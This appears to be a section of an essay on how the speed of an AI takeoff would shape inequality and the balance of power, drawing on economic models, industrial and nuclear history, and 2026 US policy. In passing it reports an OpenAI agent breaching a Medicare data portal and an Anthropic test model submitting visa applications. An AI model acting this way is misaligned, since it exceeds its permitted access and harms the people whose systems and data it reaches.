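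### Whether inequality would keep growing

Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can do everything, inequality would keep increasing unless governments stopped it. In the past, when rich people saved more, the extra capital raised wages and lowered the return on their investments. Full automation would remove this correction. Rich people also tend to save a larger fraction of their income and earn higher returns, so the wealth gap would keep growing.

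Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and live on their investments. One saves 80% of its income and the other saves 50%. If investments earn 5% a year, the first family is about 1.5 times as rich as the second after 30 years. If they earn 20%, it is almost five times as rich. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, so small differences in saving would matter much sooner than they do now.

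The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from zero, where everyone has the same income, to one, where a single person has all of it. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. Trammell and Patel suggest it could reach 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality between countries would probably also persist. Poor countries have been catching up by combining imported machines with their own cheap labour, and that approach would stop working if machines no longer needed labour.

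Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep tax on capital, coordinated between countries, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. A tax in only one country would drive investment abroad, and faster growth would speed this up. At a 5% return, an investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs about ten years to have twice as much there as at home. At a 100% return, it takes a year or less. A tax on land and natural resources would avoid this problem, but they account for only about 5% of world income today.

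They also propose smaller measures, such as making it easier for small savers to pool their money, encouraging fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public, and requiring rich people to spend a minimum percentage of their wealth. The spending requirement would limit how quickly fortunes could grow without taking them away.

The economist Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a rising capital share is much more likely than one that reaches 100%. Labour's share would vanish only if people had no advantage over machines at anything, or if capital kept growing without limit. People add capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss in value and reward them for saving. Rapid progress raises the return they need, because each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3%, every new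 machine has to earn at least 33% a year, however many already exist. Otherwise investment levels off, perhaps with a capital share of 70% or 80%.

Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel move quickly from easy substitution to an economy without labour income. But whether labour income disappears entirely matters less for the distribution of power than it might seem, because even a capital share of 80% would leave the bottom half with little of the country's income if ownership stayed as it is. Faster obsolescence of capital could also hurt workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, raising capital's depreciation rate from 10% to 30% a year cuts its long-run growth from 18% to 8%. Wages would then collapse if machines took over more than 8% of the remaining tasks each year, a much slower pace than would be needed at 10% depreciation.

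Albrecht also objects that a tax on capital could reduce wages. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government takes half of investment income, savers will pay for a new machine only if it earns 8% before tax. Firms therefore buy fewer machines, and workers who would have used them produce and earn less. A worldwide tax wouldn't solve this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more investment falls in response to the tax.

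Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, but think limiting inequality would be worth it. Workers could also gain overall if the government gave them the revenue and the payments exceeded their lost wages. This becomes more likely as automation advances, because there is less wage income to lose and more capital income to tax. Albrecht's objection is therefore strongest early in a slow takeoff, when most people still live on their wages. A fast takeoff would make the objection less relevant, but would also give governments far less time to agree on a tax before investors could move their capital elsewhere.

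## What earlier technological transitions did to the distribution of power

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case of gradual technological change, and it lasted long enough to show whether rivals catch up and how workers fare in the meantime. The atomic bomb and the Spanish conquest of Mexico are closer to what people fear from a fast takeoff, because in both, one side suddenly had weapons that its opponents could not match.

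### Britain's lead over its rivals

Britain began mechanising cotton spinning in the 1770s and remained the leading industrial country for about a century. By 1860 it had 2% of the world's people and more than 40% of the world's modern industrial capacity. Its share of total world output was much smaller, since most of the world still lived by farming.

Forethought says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and on that basis suggests the American share could reach 70%. This is probably too high. In the economist Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, Britain's share rose from about 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870, and the increase is eightfold only if measured from around 1500, long before the first factories. If American output grew relative to everyone else's as Britain's did between 1700 and 1870, the United States would go from a quarter of world output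 to just over half. That would barely be enough for it to outgrow the rest of the world alone, and Britain's rise took 170 years.

Parliament tried to keep the new technology in Britain. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the export of machinery or the emigration of skilled workers. During the wars with France, anyone who recruited workers for a foreign employer risked a £500 fine and a year in prison, and the workers could lose their nationality and property. About 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers moved to France in the eighteenth century anyway, and smugglers took machines across the Channel in fishing boats.

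At first the workers mattered more than the machines. A spinning mule, one of the most advanced machines of its day, reached Philadelphia in 1783, but a local mechanic tried and failed to assemble it. Samuel Slater left Derbyshire after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania was paying people to build textile machinery, and went on to set up cotton mills in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell, an American merchant, obtained the design of the power loom in 1810 and 1811, when British factories had hardly begun to use it.

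In 1817, British ironmaking was about 35 years ahead of French. That year the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud toured a leading Welsh ironworks, and he soon hired about 50 British workers to bring its methods to France. By the mid-1840s, his company was the fifth-largest iron producer in France. Britain's lead in this one industry gave it profits but no control over France. Kokotajlo claims that a country 30 years ahead could often have conquered the others, but that claim concerns military technology in general.

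Britain let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 but kept restricting exports of machinery until 1843. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) finds that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. Workers could leave knowing how to build machines that they could not legally ship. The government issued export licences case by case, and between 1825 and 1843 it refused only about a tenth of more than 2,000 applications. British machine builders wanted foreign customers, as American AI companies do now, while textile manufacturers feared foreign competitors.

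Britain's lead shrank once other countries had trained their own workers. Britain produced 45% of the combined manufacturing output of Britain, France, Germany and the United States in 1825–34, but only 35% in 1875–84. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s. This supports the gradualist view that technology spreads to rivals even when the leader tries to stop it. But the spread took decades, and Britain meanwhile gained an empire that eventually ruled about a quarter of the world's people. Its power faded much sooner over countries that could copy its machines than over those that couldn't.

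### The countries that fell behind

In 1800, income per person in Britain was about five times as high as in what is now Mali. Today it is about 25 times as high, after adjusting for lower prices in Mali. The first figure is rough, because economists have no direct estimate for Mali before 1950 and use figures for West Africa instead. But the gap clearly widened, as it typically did between rich and poor countries.

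An income gap can widen fivefold over two centuries if growth rates differ by only about 0.7 percentage points a year. Mali also got richer, but more slowly. The technology eventually reached it, so the problem had more to do with how long each invention took to arrive and how much people then used it than with secrecy.

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how soon 25 technologies reached 139 countries, and how intensively people then used them, over about two centuries. New technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner, and the internet arrived only about six years after it reached rich ones. But the gap in how intensively people use these technologies has grown. A factory needs reliable power, roads, managers and money to buy machines, and those machines save less where wages are low. A machine that costs $10,000 a year to run and replaces one worker saves money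 where that worker earns $15,000 but loses money where the worker earns $2,000.

Politics made the gap worse in ways that are hard to measure, because a country that falls behind can lose control of the policies it would need to catch up. France conquered what is now Mali in the late nineteenth century and ruled it until 1960, so Malians had little say over schools, tariffs or investment while other latecomers, such as Japan, were industrialising.

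The measured gap between the best American and Chinese AI models is only months, but it is almost no evidence about a country like Mali. The gradualist view could be right about the few countries that compete at the frontier without being right about most others.

### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, throughout their economies than by inventing them first or dominating a new industry. To do this, he says, a country mainly needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to different kinds of work.

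Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, and many historians treat that lead as the key to its rise. But the United States became the most productive economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through one American industry after another. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and seemed about to overtake the United States. American firms then used computers more widely, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

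Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, accept much of this history but question its implications. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics, objects that the theory works mainly in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will have general uses. The benefits also take decades to arrive, longer than most politicians plan for. Ding replies that researchers can identify some of these technologies early, for example by counting how many kinds of patents mention them.

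David Kang, another reviewer, thinks other factors probably did more to stop Japan from overtaking the United States. Japan had far fewer people, and Kang puts even more weight on a complacent political culture that avoided economic reform. Ding replied that Japan came closer than its smaller population would suggest. Its economy reached 71% of the size of the American one in the early 1990s, and China's is now at about 65%. These explanations could all be partly right, and they are hard to separate with so few great powers to compare.

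Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Ding leaves this question open in his reply, although it may matter more than the other objections. His theory depends on engineers being scarce. If AI could do the engineering needed to install AI, a country with few engineers but enough computing power and access to the models could catch up quickly.

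Ding's history counts against the idea that a company or country with the best model will automatically become dominant. Power can still become concentrated, however. The United States adopted new technologies more widely than its rivals and became far more powerful than any of them. Ding does not cover who gained power within each country.

### Wages and votes in industrial Britain

While Britain was pulling ahead of other countries, most British workers gained little. According to Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages, which allow for inflation, rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. The yearly growth rates show when the change came:

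| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Labour's share of British national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth. The share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%, partly at the expense of landowners. Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. New machines raised the return on capital from about 10% to over 20%, and factory owners saved much of this income and built more factories. Once there was enough capital to use the new technology fully, wages began to rise with output. In Korinek and Suh's model of AI, wages also depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, but in Britain investment took more than a working lifetime to catch up.

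Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster and output grew more slowly than Allen estimates, which would make workers the main winners. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees with Allen that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy, but finds that labour's share of income changed little.

Both of Crafts's findings can be true if the things workers bought became more expensive relative to the things they made. Suppose a cloth worker's pay buys 46% more cloth but only 12% more of what the family consumes, because food has become more expensive relative to cloth. The employer still pays the same share of the cloth's value in wages, but the family is only slightly better off. If this happened, workers did badly for decades without much income moving to factory owners, and the pause is a weaker precedent for AI shifting income from workers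 to owners. Even in Allen's figures, labour's share measured in the prices of the time falls by only five percentage points between 1801 and 1841.

The experience of cotton workers is less disputed. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes two waves of automation with opposite effects. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 it took 300. This helped many workers, because abundant, cheap yarn created jobs for people who wove it into cloth on handlooms at home. In the best years, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

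Factories then began to automate weaving as well. Handloom weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and its purchasing power fell by more than half. This happened long before machines did most of the work. In 1820 there were still about 240,000 handloom weavers, and only about 11,000 people wove in factories.

The power loom probably wasn't the only cause of the fall in handloom weavers' pay, because pay was already falling when hardly anyone used one. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers rose by about 30% between 1806 and 1820. But the new looms made it impossible for pay to recover, and few other jobs were available nearby.

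The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind, and Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' poverty was probably the reason. Economists had seen displaced spinners find work in weaving and assumed that workers displaced by later machines would also find new work. People who have watched one wave of AI create jobs could easily make the same mistake about the next.

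Acemoglu and Johnson give two reasons why workers eventually shared in the gains. Railways and other new industries created work that machines couldn't do, especially after about 1850, and workers gained the power to demand a larger share. Before 1832, fewer than 10% of British men could vote, and until 1824 the law banned workers from bargaining together. In the Peterloo Massacre of 1819, the authorities used force to break up a meeting of about 60,000 people demanding political reform in Manchester. Reforms in 1867 and 1884 gave the vote to about 60% of men, and unions obtained secure legal status in 1871.

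The dates suggest that the economic changes came first. Wages were already growing between 1830 and 1860, when most workers still had no vote and unions had little legal protection. Votes and unions more plausibly helped wages outpace output after 1860. They may also have mattered more for working hours, safety and schools, which wage figures don't measure.

The history of the cotton industry supports the view that gradual change can concentrate power even when no single company gets far ahead. The industry was highly competitive and many inventors died poor, but factory owners as a group gained income and political influence decades before workers did. The concentration ended because owners still needed workers, who used that leverage to organise.

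### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb was a much more abrupt change. The United States destroyed two cities about three years after starting the Manhattan Project, and no other country had a bomb until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. If a sudden lead in a decisive weapon were enough to dominate the world, the United States should have been able to do so in those four years.

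But the United States had very few bombs. According to declassified figures, it had nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Assembling one took 39 people more than two days, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949, an American military committee assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States had also cut its armed forces from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, so it would have struggled to occupy a country as large as the Soviet Union.

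The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from extending its power in Europe. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. The United States and its allies flew in supplies for almost a year.

The American lead in nuclear weapons ended sooner than the country's leaders expected. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the next month. Spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given them a detailed description of the bomb used on Nagasaki, and the Soviet version was close to a copy. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet program a year or two. Soviet scientists also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and the American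 government had published a general account of how it built one.

A longer American nuclear monopoly might have been more dangerous, because it ended just as the United States was starting to build bombs fast enough to change what it could do with them. The country had about 300 bombs in 1950 and more than 1,000 in 1953. It built many of them in response to the Soviet test and the Korean War, but it could probably have built a large arsenal without either.

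The advantage of leading in AI likewise depends on how much the leader can build before rivals catch up. Copying software takes far less time than making plutonium, so an AI developer could use a new capability widely within days. If it also needed robots or missiles, slow production would limit it, as it limited the United States in 1946.

Restraint also played a part, since American leaders rejected calls for a preventive war. But they had 13 bombs when they held back, and might have acted differently with 1,000 and no fear of retaliation.

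A technology can give one person more control within a country even if it doesn't give that country control of the world. The atomic bomb concentrated power this way in the United States. In September 1948, the government adopted a policy that left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. Presidents still have that authority, long after the end of the American nuclear monopoly that gave rise to it.

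### The Spanish conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers and 16 horses. Just over two years later, he conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, one of the largest cities in the world. The Spaniards had steel swords and armour, guns, crossbows and ocean-going ships. Europeans had developed this technology over centuries, but the Aztecs encountered it all at once.

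Cortés needed local allies as well as better weapons to defeat the Aztecs. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them. Cortés survived because the people of Tlaxcala, longstanding enemies of the Aztecs, gave him refuge and soldiers. When he returned to besiege the city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, who did most of the fighting and carried the supplies.

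Smallpox arrived from Cuba in 1520 and spread through a population with no immunity. It killed a large part of the city's people, including the new emperor, shortly before the siege. Without this unplanned epidemic, the Aztecs would have had far more soldiers and a more experienced leader.

The Spanish Crown gained more than Cortés did. It appointed him governor in 1522 but soon sent its own officials to limit his power, and in 1535 it installed a viceroy. The Tlaxcalans received some privileges for their help but also became Spanish subjects. Spain ruled for 300 years, until it lost a war of independence in 1821. By then the descendants of both colonists and conquered people had European weapons, and access to them was no longer the most important division.

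Of these cases, Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs best supports Bostrom's view that a small group with better technology could win before its opponents adapted. But Cortés needed tens of thousands of allies, who joined him because they had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. A group with advanced AI might find allies similarly by offering each side in an existing conflict help against the other. If it could use machines as soldiers instead, potential allies could no longer limit its power by refusing to help.

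### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of these technologies replaced human labour in general. Power looms took over weaving, but railways and offices still needed people. Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans to take Tenochtitlan, and Britain needed workers to run its factories. This dependence on workers is a large part of why power spread again in Britain. Ricardo wrote in 1821 that if machines could do all the work, nobody would demand labour.

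The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson direct, thinks workers are more likely to benefit from AI if companies use it to create new tasks for people, and that workers will also need political and bargaining power. This lesson is reasonable for the early years of a slow takeoff, but it would be much less useful once AI could do the new tasks too.

Earlier technologies also did little to speed up their own development. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools made better machine tools, but people still had to come up with each improvement. Britain's head start therefore didn't make its inventors ten times as productive as French ones. If AI gave its leading developers that kind of advantage over their rivals, their lead could probably last longer than past leads suggest.

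On the other hand, AI could be easier to copy. France needed British ironworkers because ironworking was a manual skill that took years to learn. Someone who stole an AI model's files would have its skills immediately, if they had the computers to run it. So AI could help both leaders advance faster and others catch up faster, and we cannot tell from history which effect would be stronger.

The famous cases are also a biased sample, since people remember Cortés because he won. Pánfilo de Narváez, another Spanish commander with similar weapons, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men. He found neither a rich empire to seize nor a large army of allies, and only four of those who marched inland survived. Anyone who judged Spanish technology from Mexico alone would greatly overestimate its power. Someone who judged from the atomic bomb alone could make the opposite mistake and underestimate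 the power a new technology gives, because one monopoly that ended peacefully doesn't show that the next one would.

The pace of change may be the most important difference. If AI repeated Engels' pause at ten times the speed, wages would lag behind output for six years instead of 60, but political reform would also have to happen ten times faster to keep up. Britain took 86 years to get from the first major extension of the vote, in 1832, to votes for nearly all men in 1918, and Parliament would have to do the same in less than nine. It passed the 1918 reform during a world war, when the government's need for millions of soldiers and factory workers gave it a reason to hurry, and automation would remove that need.

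## Whether governments or AI companies end up in control

The American government owned the atomic bomb from the start, because it had paid for the research and employed the people who did it. Private companies built today's most capable AI systems, mostly with private money. Governments could still take control of those systems, but the companies know far more than governments do about what the systems can do.

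### What each side has

A government can use force that no company can match. An AI developer may be worth more than a trillion dollars, but police could occupy its offices and data centres in an afternoon. Most governments would try milder measures first.

| Instrument | How a government could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Require tests or licences, impose fines, order a halt | Legislatures are slow, and companies can lobby or sue |
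| Procurement | Buy only from companies that accept its terms | Matters less to a company with many other customers |
| Export controls | Stop chips or models from going abroad | Smugglers and foreign suppliers can get round them |
| Land and energy | Refuse or delay permits for data centres and power lines | Doesn't affect data centres that are already running |
| Nationalisation | Take over the company and its models | Key employees may leave |

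Nationalising an AI company would be easier to order than to carry out, because the government would need people who can keep the chips running, understand the unreleased models and decide which experiments to try next. If the few hundred people who can do this resigned, the government would own a lot of expensive hardware and a model that could be out of date within months. This obstacle would shrink as AI took over the research, because the government would also acquire the AIs doing that work, as long as they obeyed their new owner.

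Companies also have revenue to spend on lobbying, and products that officials come to rely on. Their biggest advantage may be knowledge. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups wrote in a September 2026 letter to the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do" (ARI, 2026). These groups want stricter regulation, so they have reason to put the point strongly. But even well-informed agencies depend on what companies tell them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

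Governments can also learn about incidents months after they happen. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A three-month delay would take up half of a six-month takeoff, though it would matter little in one that lasted ten years.

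### How speed changes the contest

A slow takeoff gives legislatures time to pass a law, see how companies get round it and pass a better one. Companies can use the same years to lobby, fund candidates and make government agencies dependent on their products. Veronica Irwin, who co-wrote "The strongest AI bills yet", expects AI money in the 2028 American elections to far exceed that in the 2026 midterms. But the side that spends more doesn't always win, and a poll by the newsletter that published the article found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down.

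A fast takeoff favours people who can act without anyone else's approval. A president can issue an order in a day, and a chief executive can decide just as quickly to keep a new model secret or use it inside the company. Legislators, judges, shareholders and most employees might learn about these decisions only afterwards.

The president and the company's chief executive might also prefer a deal to a fight. The president would want the company's systems, and the chief executive would want protection from seizure and regulation. A deal would take power from the legislature, though it would be hard to say whether the government or the company had ended up in control. Government control protects the public only if the rest of the government can still overrule the person in charge, who might otherwise use the systems to stage a coup.

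### Forecasts of a government takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the American government would take over AGI development, probably by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to recognise the military importance of superintelligence, and thought start-ups could not protect it from Chinese spies or be trusted to command it. The companies would still do much of the work, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do when they build aircraft for the armed forces.

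American officials now take frontier AI much more seriously as a security matter, but they have not taken over a developer. Investors don't seem to expect the government to take over Anthropic soon, since they would hardly have paid so much for its shares in November 2026 if they did.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what could happen once a project builds the first AGI. By default, the project's governing board would decide what rules the AGI follows. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The board would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one, and it would decide whether to give any power back.

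This is more likely if progress is very fast, if it stays fast for a long time, and if the project can manage without outside suppliers. It also depends on who runs the project:

- A company is the least likely to get that far. Its own government starts with much more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over or threaten to.
- A national project has no government above it. Other countries could still demand a copy of the model by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips.
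- A coalition of countries would be the hardest to stop, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside.

The argument about companies depends on the government noticing in time. In a fast takeoff, there may be little time between when a company is obviously becoming too powerful and when nobody can stop it. If officials hear about new capabilities three months late, they could miss their chance to act. A company could also make itself so useful that the government doesn't want to intervene, as Apex does in the 80,000 Hours scenario.

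Forethought tentatively concludes that the danger of an accidental world government is a reason to prefer a government-led project to a private one. Company boards were not designed to control political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit or ignore the board, and even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders. The government would probably step in eventually anyway, but in a hurry and without its allies.

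On this view, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run the project under a temporary agreement that its members had to renegotiate after some years. Each member country would have a fixed share of the vote. If votes depended on population, a country could win control after AGI by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. These conclusions leave out other considerations, such as whether a government project would be slower or less competent.

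### Whether a national race would defeat its own purpose

The usual argument for a national project is that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind this argument and try to show that they count against it: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

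If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, since it could make their nuclear weapons useless. They might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Better security could stop rivals from using spies to keep up and erase the American lead, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

Winning could also destroy what the United States was trying to protect, because a system able to defeat foreign armies would give the few people controlling it a decisive advantage over other Americans. Katzke and Futerman think a race would make this danger worse, because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, leaving no time for public debate about who should control the system or what limits it should have.

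Most of this applies only to a fast takeoff. If gradual progress kept rivals roughly level, these dangers would be smaller, and the rivals would have much less reason to race.

A government could acknowledge all of these dangers and still decide to race. In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race.

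Katzke and Futerman reply that each country would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be more than one in two. The argument therefore depends on how bad victory would be for the winner, and a president who expected to control the winning system might judge that very differently from the rest of the country.

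### How the American government used its powers in 2026

The clearest case of a government punishing an AI company came in February 2026. The US Defence Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures.

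The government could hurt Anthropic but could not quickly make it give in. It also had less need to, because OpenAI was willing to supply the department. Competition between developers helps a government by giving it other suppliers. If one company had been far ahead, the department would have had no good alternative, and seizing the company might have looked much more attractive.

At that time the administration was still dismissing most concerns about AI and national security, and trying to override state AI safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The change suggests that governments can react within months when a new capability is alarming and public. It gives much less reason to expect a quick reaction to capabilities that a company keeps secret.

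In October 2026, a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force commissioned a report on three kinds of risk: attacks on computer networks and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of the models.

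Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, and it relies on an accord between Trump and company leaders that Trump has called "morally binding".

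On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Passing a law would take much longer than four weeks. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and the accord gives the government no legal power over a company that misses a deadline.

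### What Congress could add

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
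| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Distinctive power | Least prescriptive of the three | A full licensing system | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its regulator could require companies to keep people meaningfully involved in research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Companies would face civil penalties, and states could pass stricter laws of their own (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For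 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The treatment of state AI laws shows how much the politics has changed. In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and others want to go much further and have proposed permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

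Companies can still weaken these bills before they pass. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits and data sharing in an earlier House draft could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That draft set a penalty of $1 million per violation. By mid-2026, Anthropic had reached revenue of $44 billion a year, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. Fines of that size would do little by themselves, so the power to block a release matters far more.

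Congress has also moved faster than usual. The original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. But more than four months later, the bill had been revised but had not become law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not have to follow most of it until the middle of 2028. That delay is slightly longer than the whole takeoff in Chan and colleagues' central case.

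The main exception is the Commerce Secretary's power to halt dangerous models by emergency order. That power would start almost immediately, so in a fast takeoff it might be the only part of the law that mattered. The Commerce Secretary answers to the president, so a law meant to give the public more control could mainly strengthen the White House. The power would still be better than having no way to stop a dangerous model, but Congress and the courts would need a quick way to review the orders.

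Existing laws can also be hard to enforce, partly because congressional hearings can't recover chips that have already been diverted. In December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about claims that a company called Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang denied knowing about it, and Hashim and colleagues think Congress will probably subpoena Nvidia's board.

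### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments can't nationalise a leading AI company because none is based in their country. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, warns that the world could divide into "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", with the makers deciding who gets access and on what terms. It estimates that European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

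Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has blocked exports of these machines to China, which slowed Chinese chipmaking significantly. But it did so under American pressure, and using this leverage against the United States would be much harder. ASML depends on American technology, which gives the American government a say over its exports. Europe also relies on the United States for defence, cloud computing and energy.

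The European Union's other main source of leverage is its market. The EU accounts for about 17% of world output, and American developers will need foreign customers if a single training run comes to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The EU could offer access to its market in return for guaranteed access to the best models. Several leading American developers have already signed its voluntary code of practice. But being an ally doesn't guarantee access. The Biden administration introduced a rule, since revoked, that limited how many advanced chips 18 EU countries could buy.

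Other countries can offer energy, money or minerals. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is using its oil wealth to buy a place in the industry, and its state-backed fund MGX is one of the main investors in Stargate, an American data-centre project. Minerals can also give a country considerable leverage. In 2025, China's restrictions on rare-earth exports disrupted foreign carmakers within weeks. But China also refines most of the world's rare earths, and a country that only mines a mineral has less leverage if its customers can buy from another mine.

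These bargaining chips would mostly be worth less in a fast takeoff:

| Bargaining chip | In a fast takeoff | In a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | The leader may be able to finish with chips it already has | A ban would limit future chips until someone built a substitute |
| Market access | A developer can do without some sales for a few months | Developers need the revenue to pay for their next models |
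| Energy and land | New data centres would take too long to build | Countries can trade sites and power for access to models |
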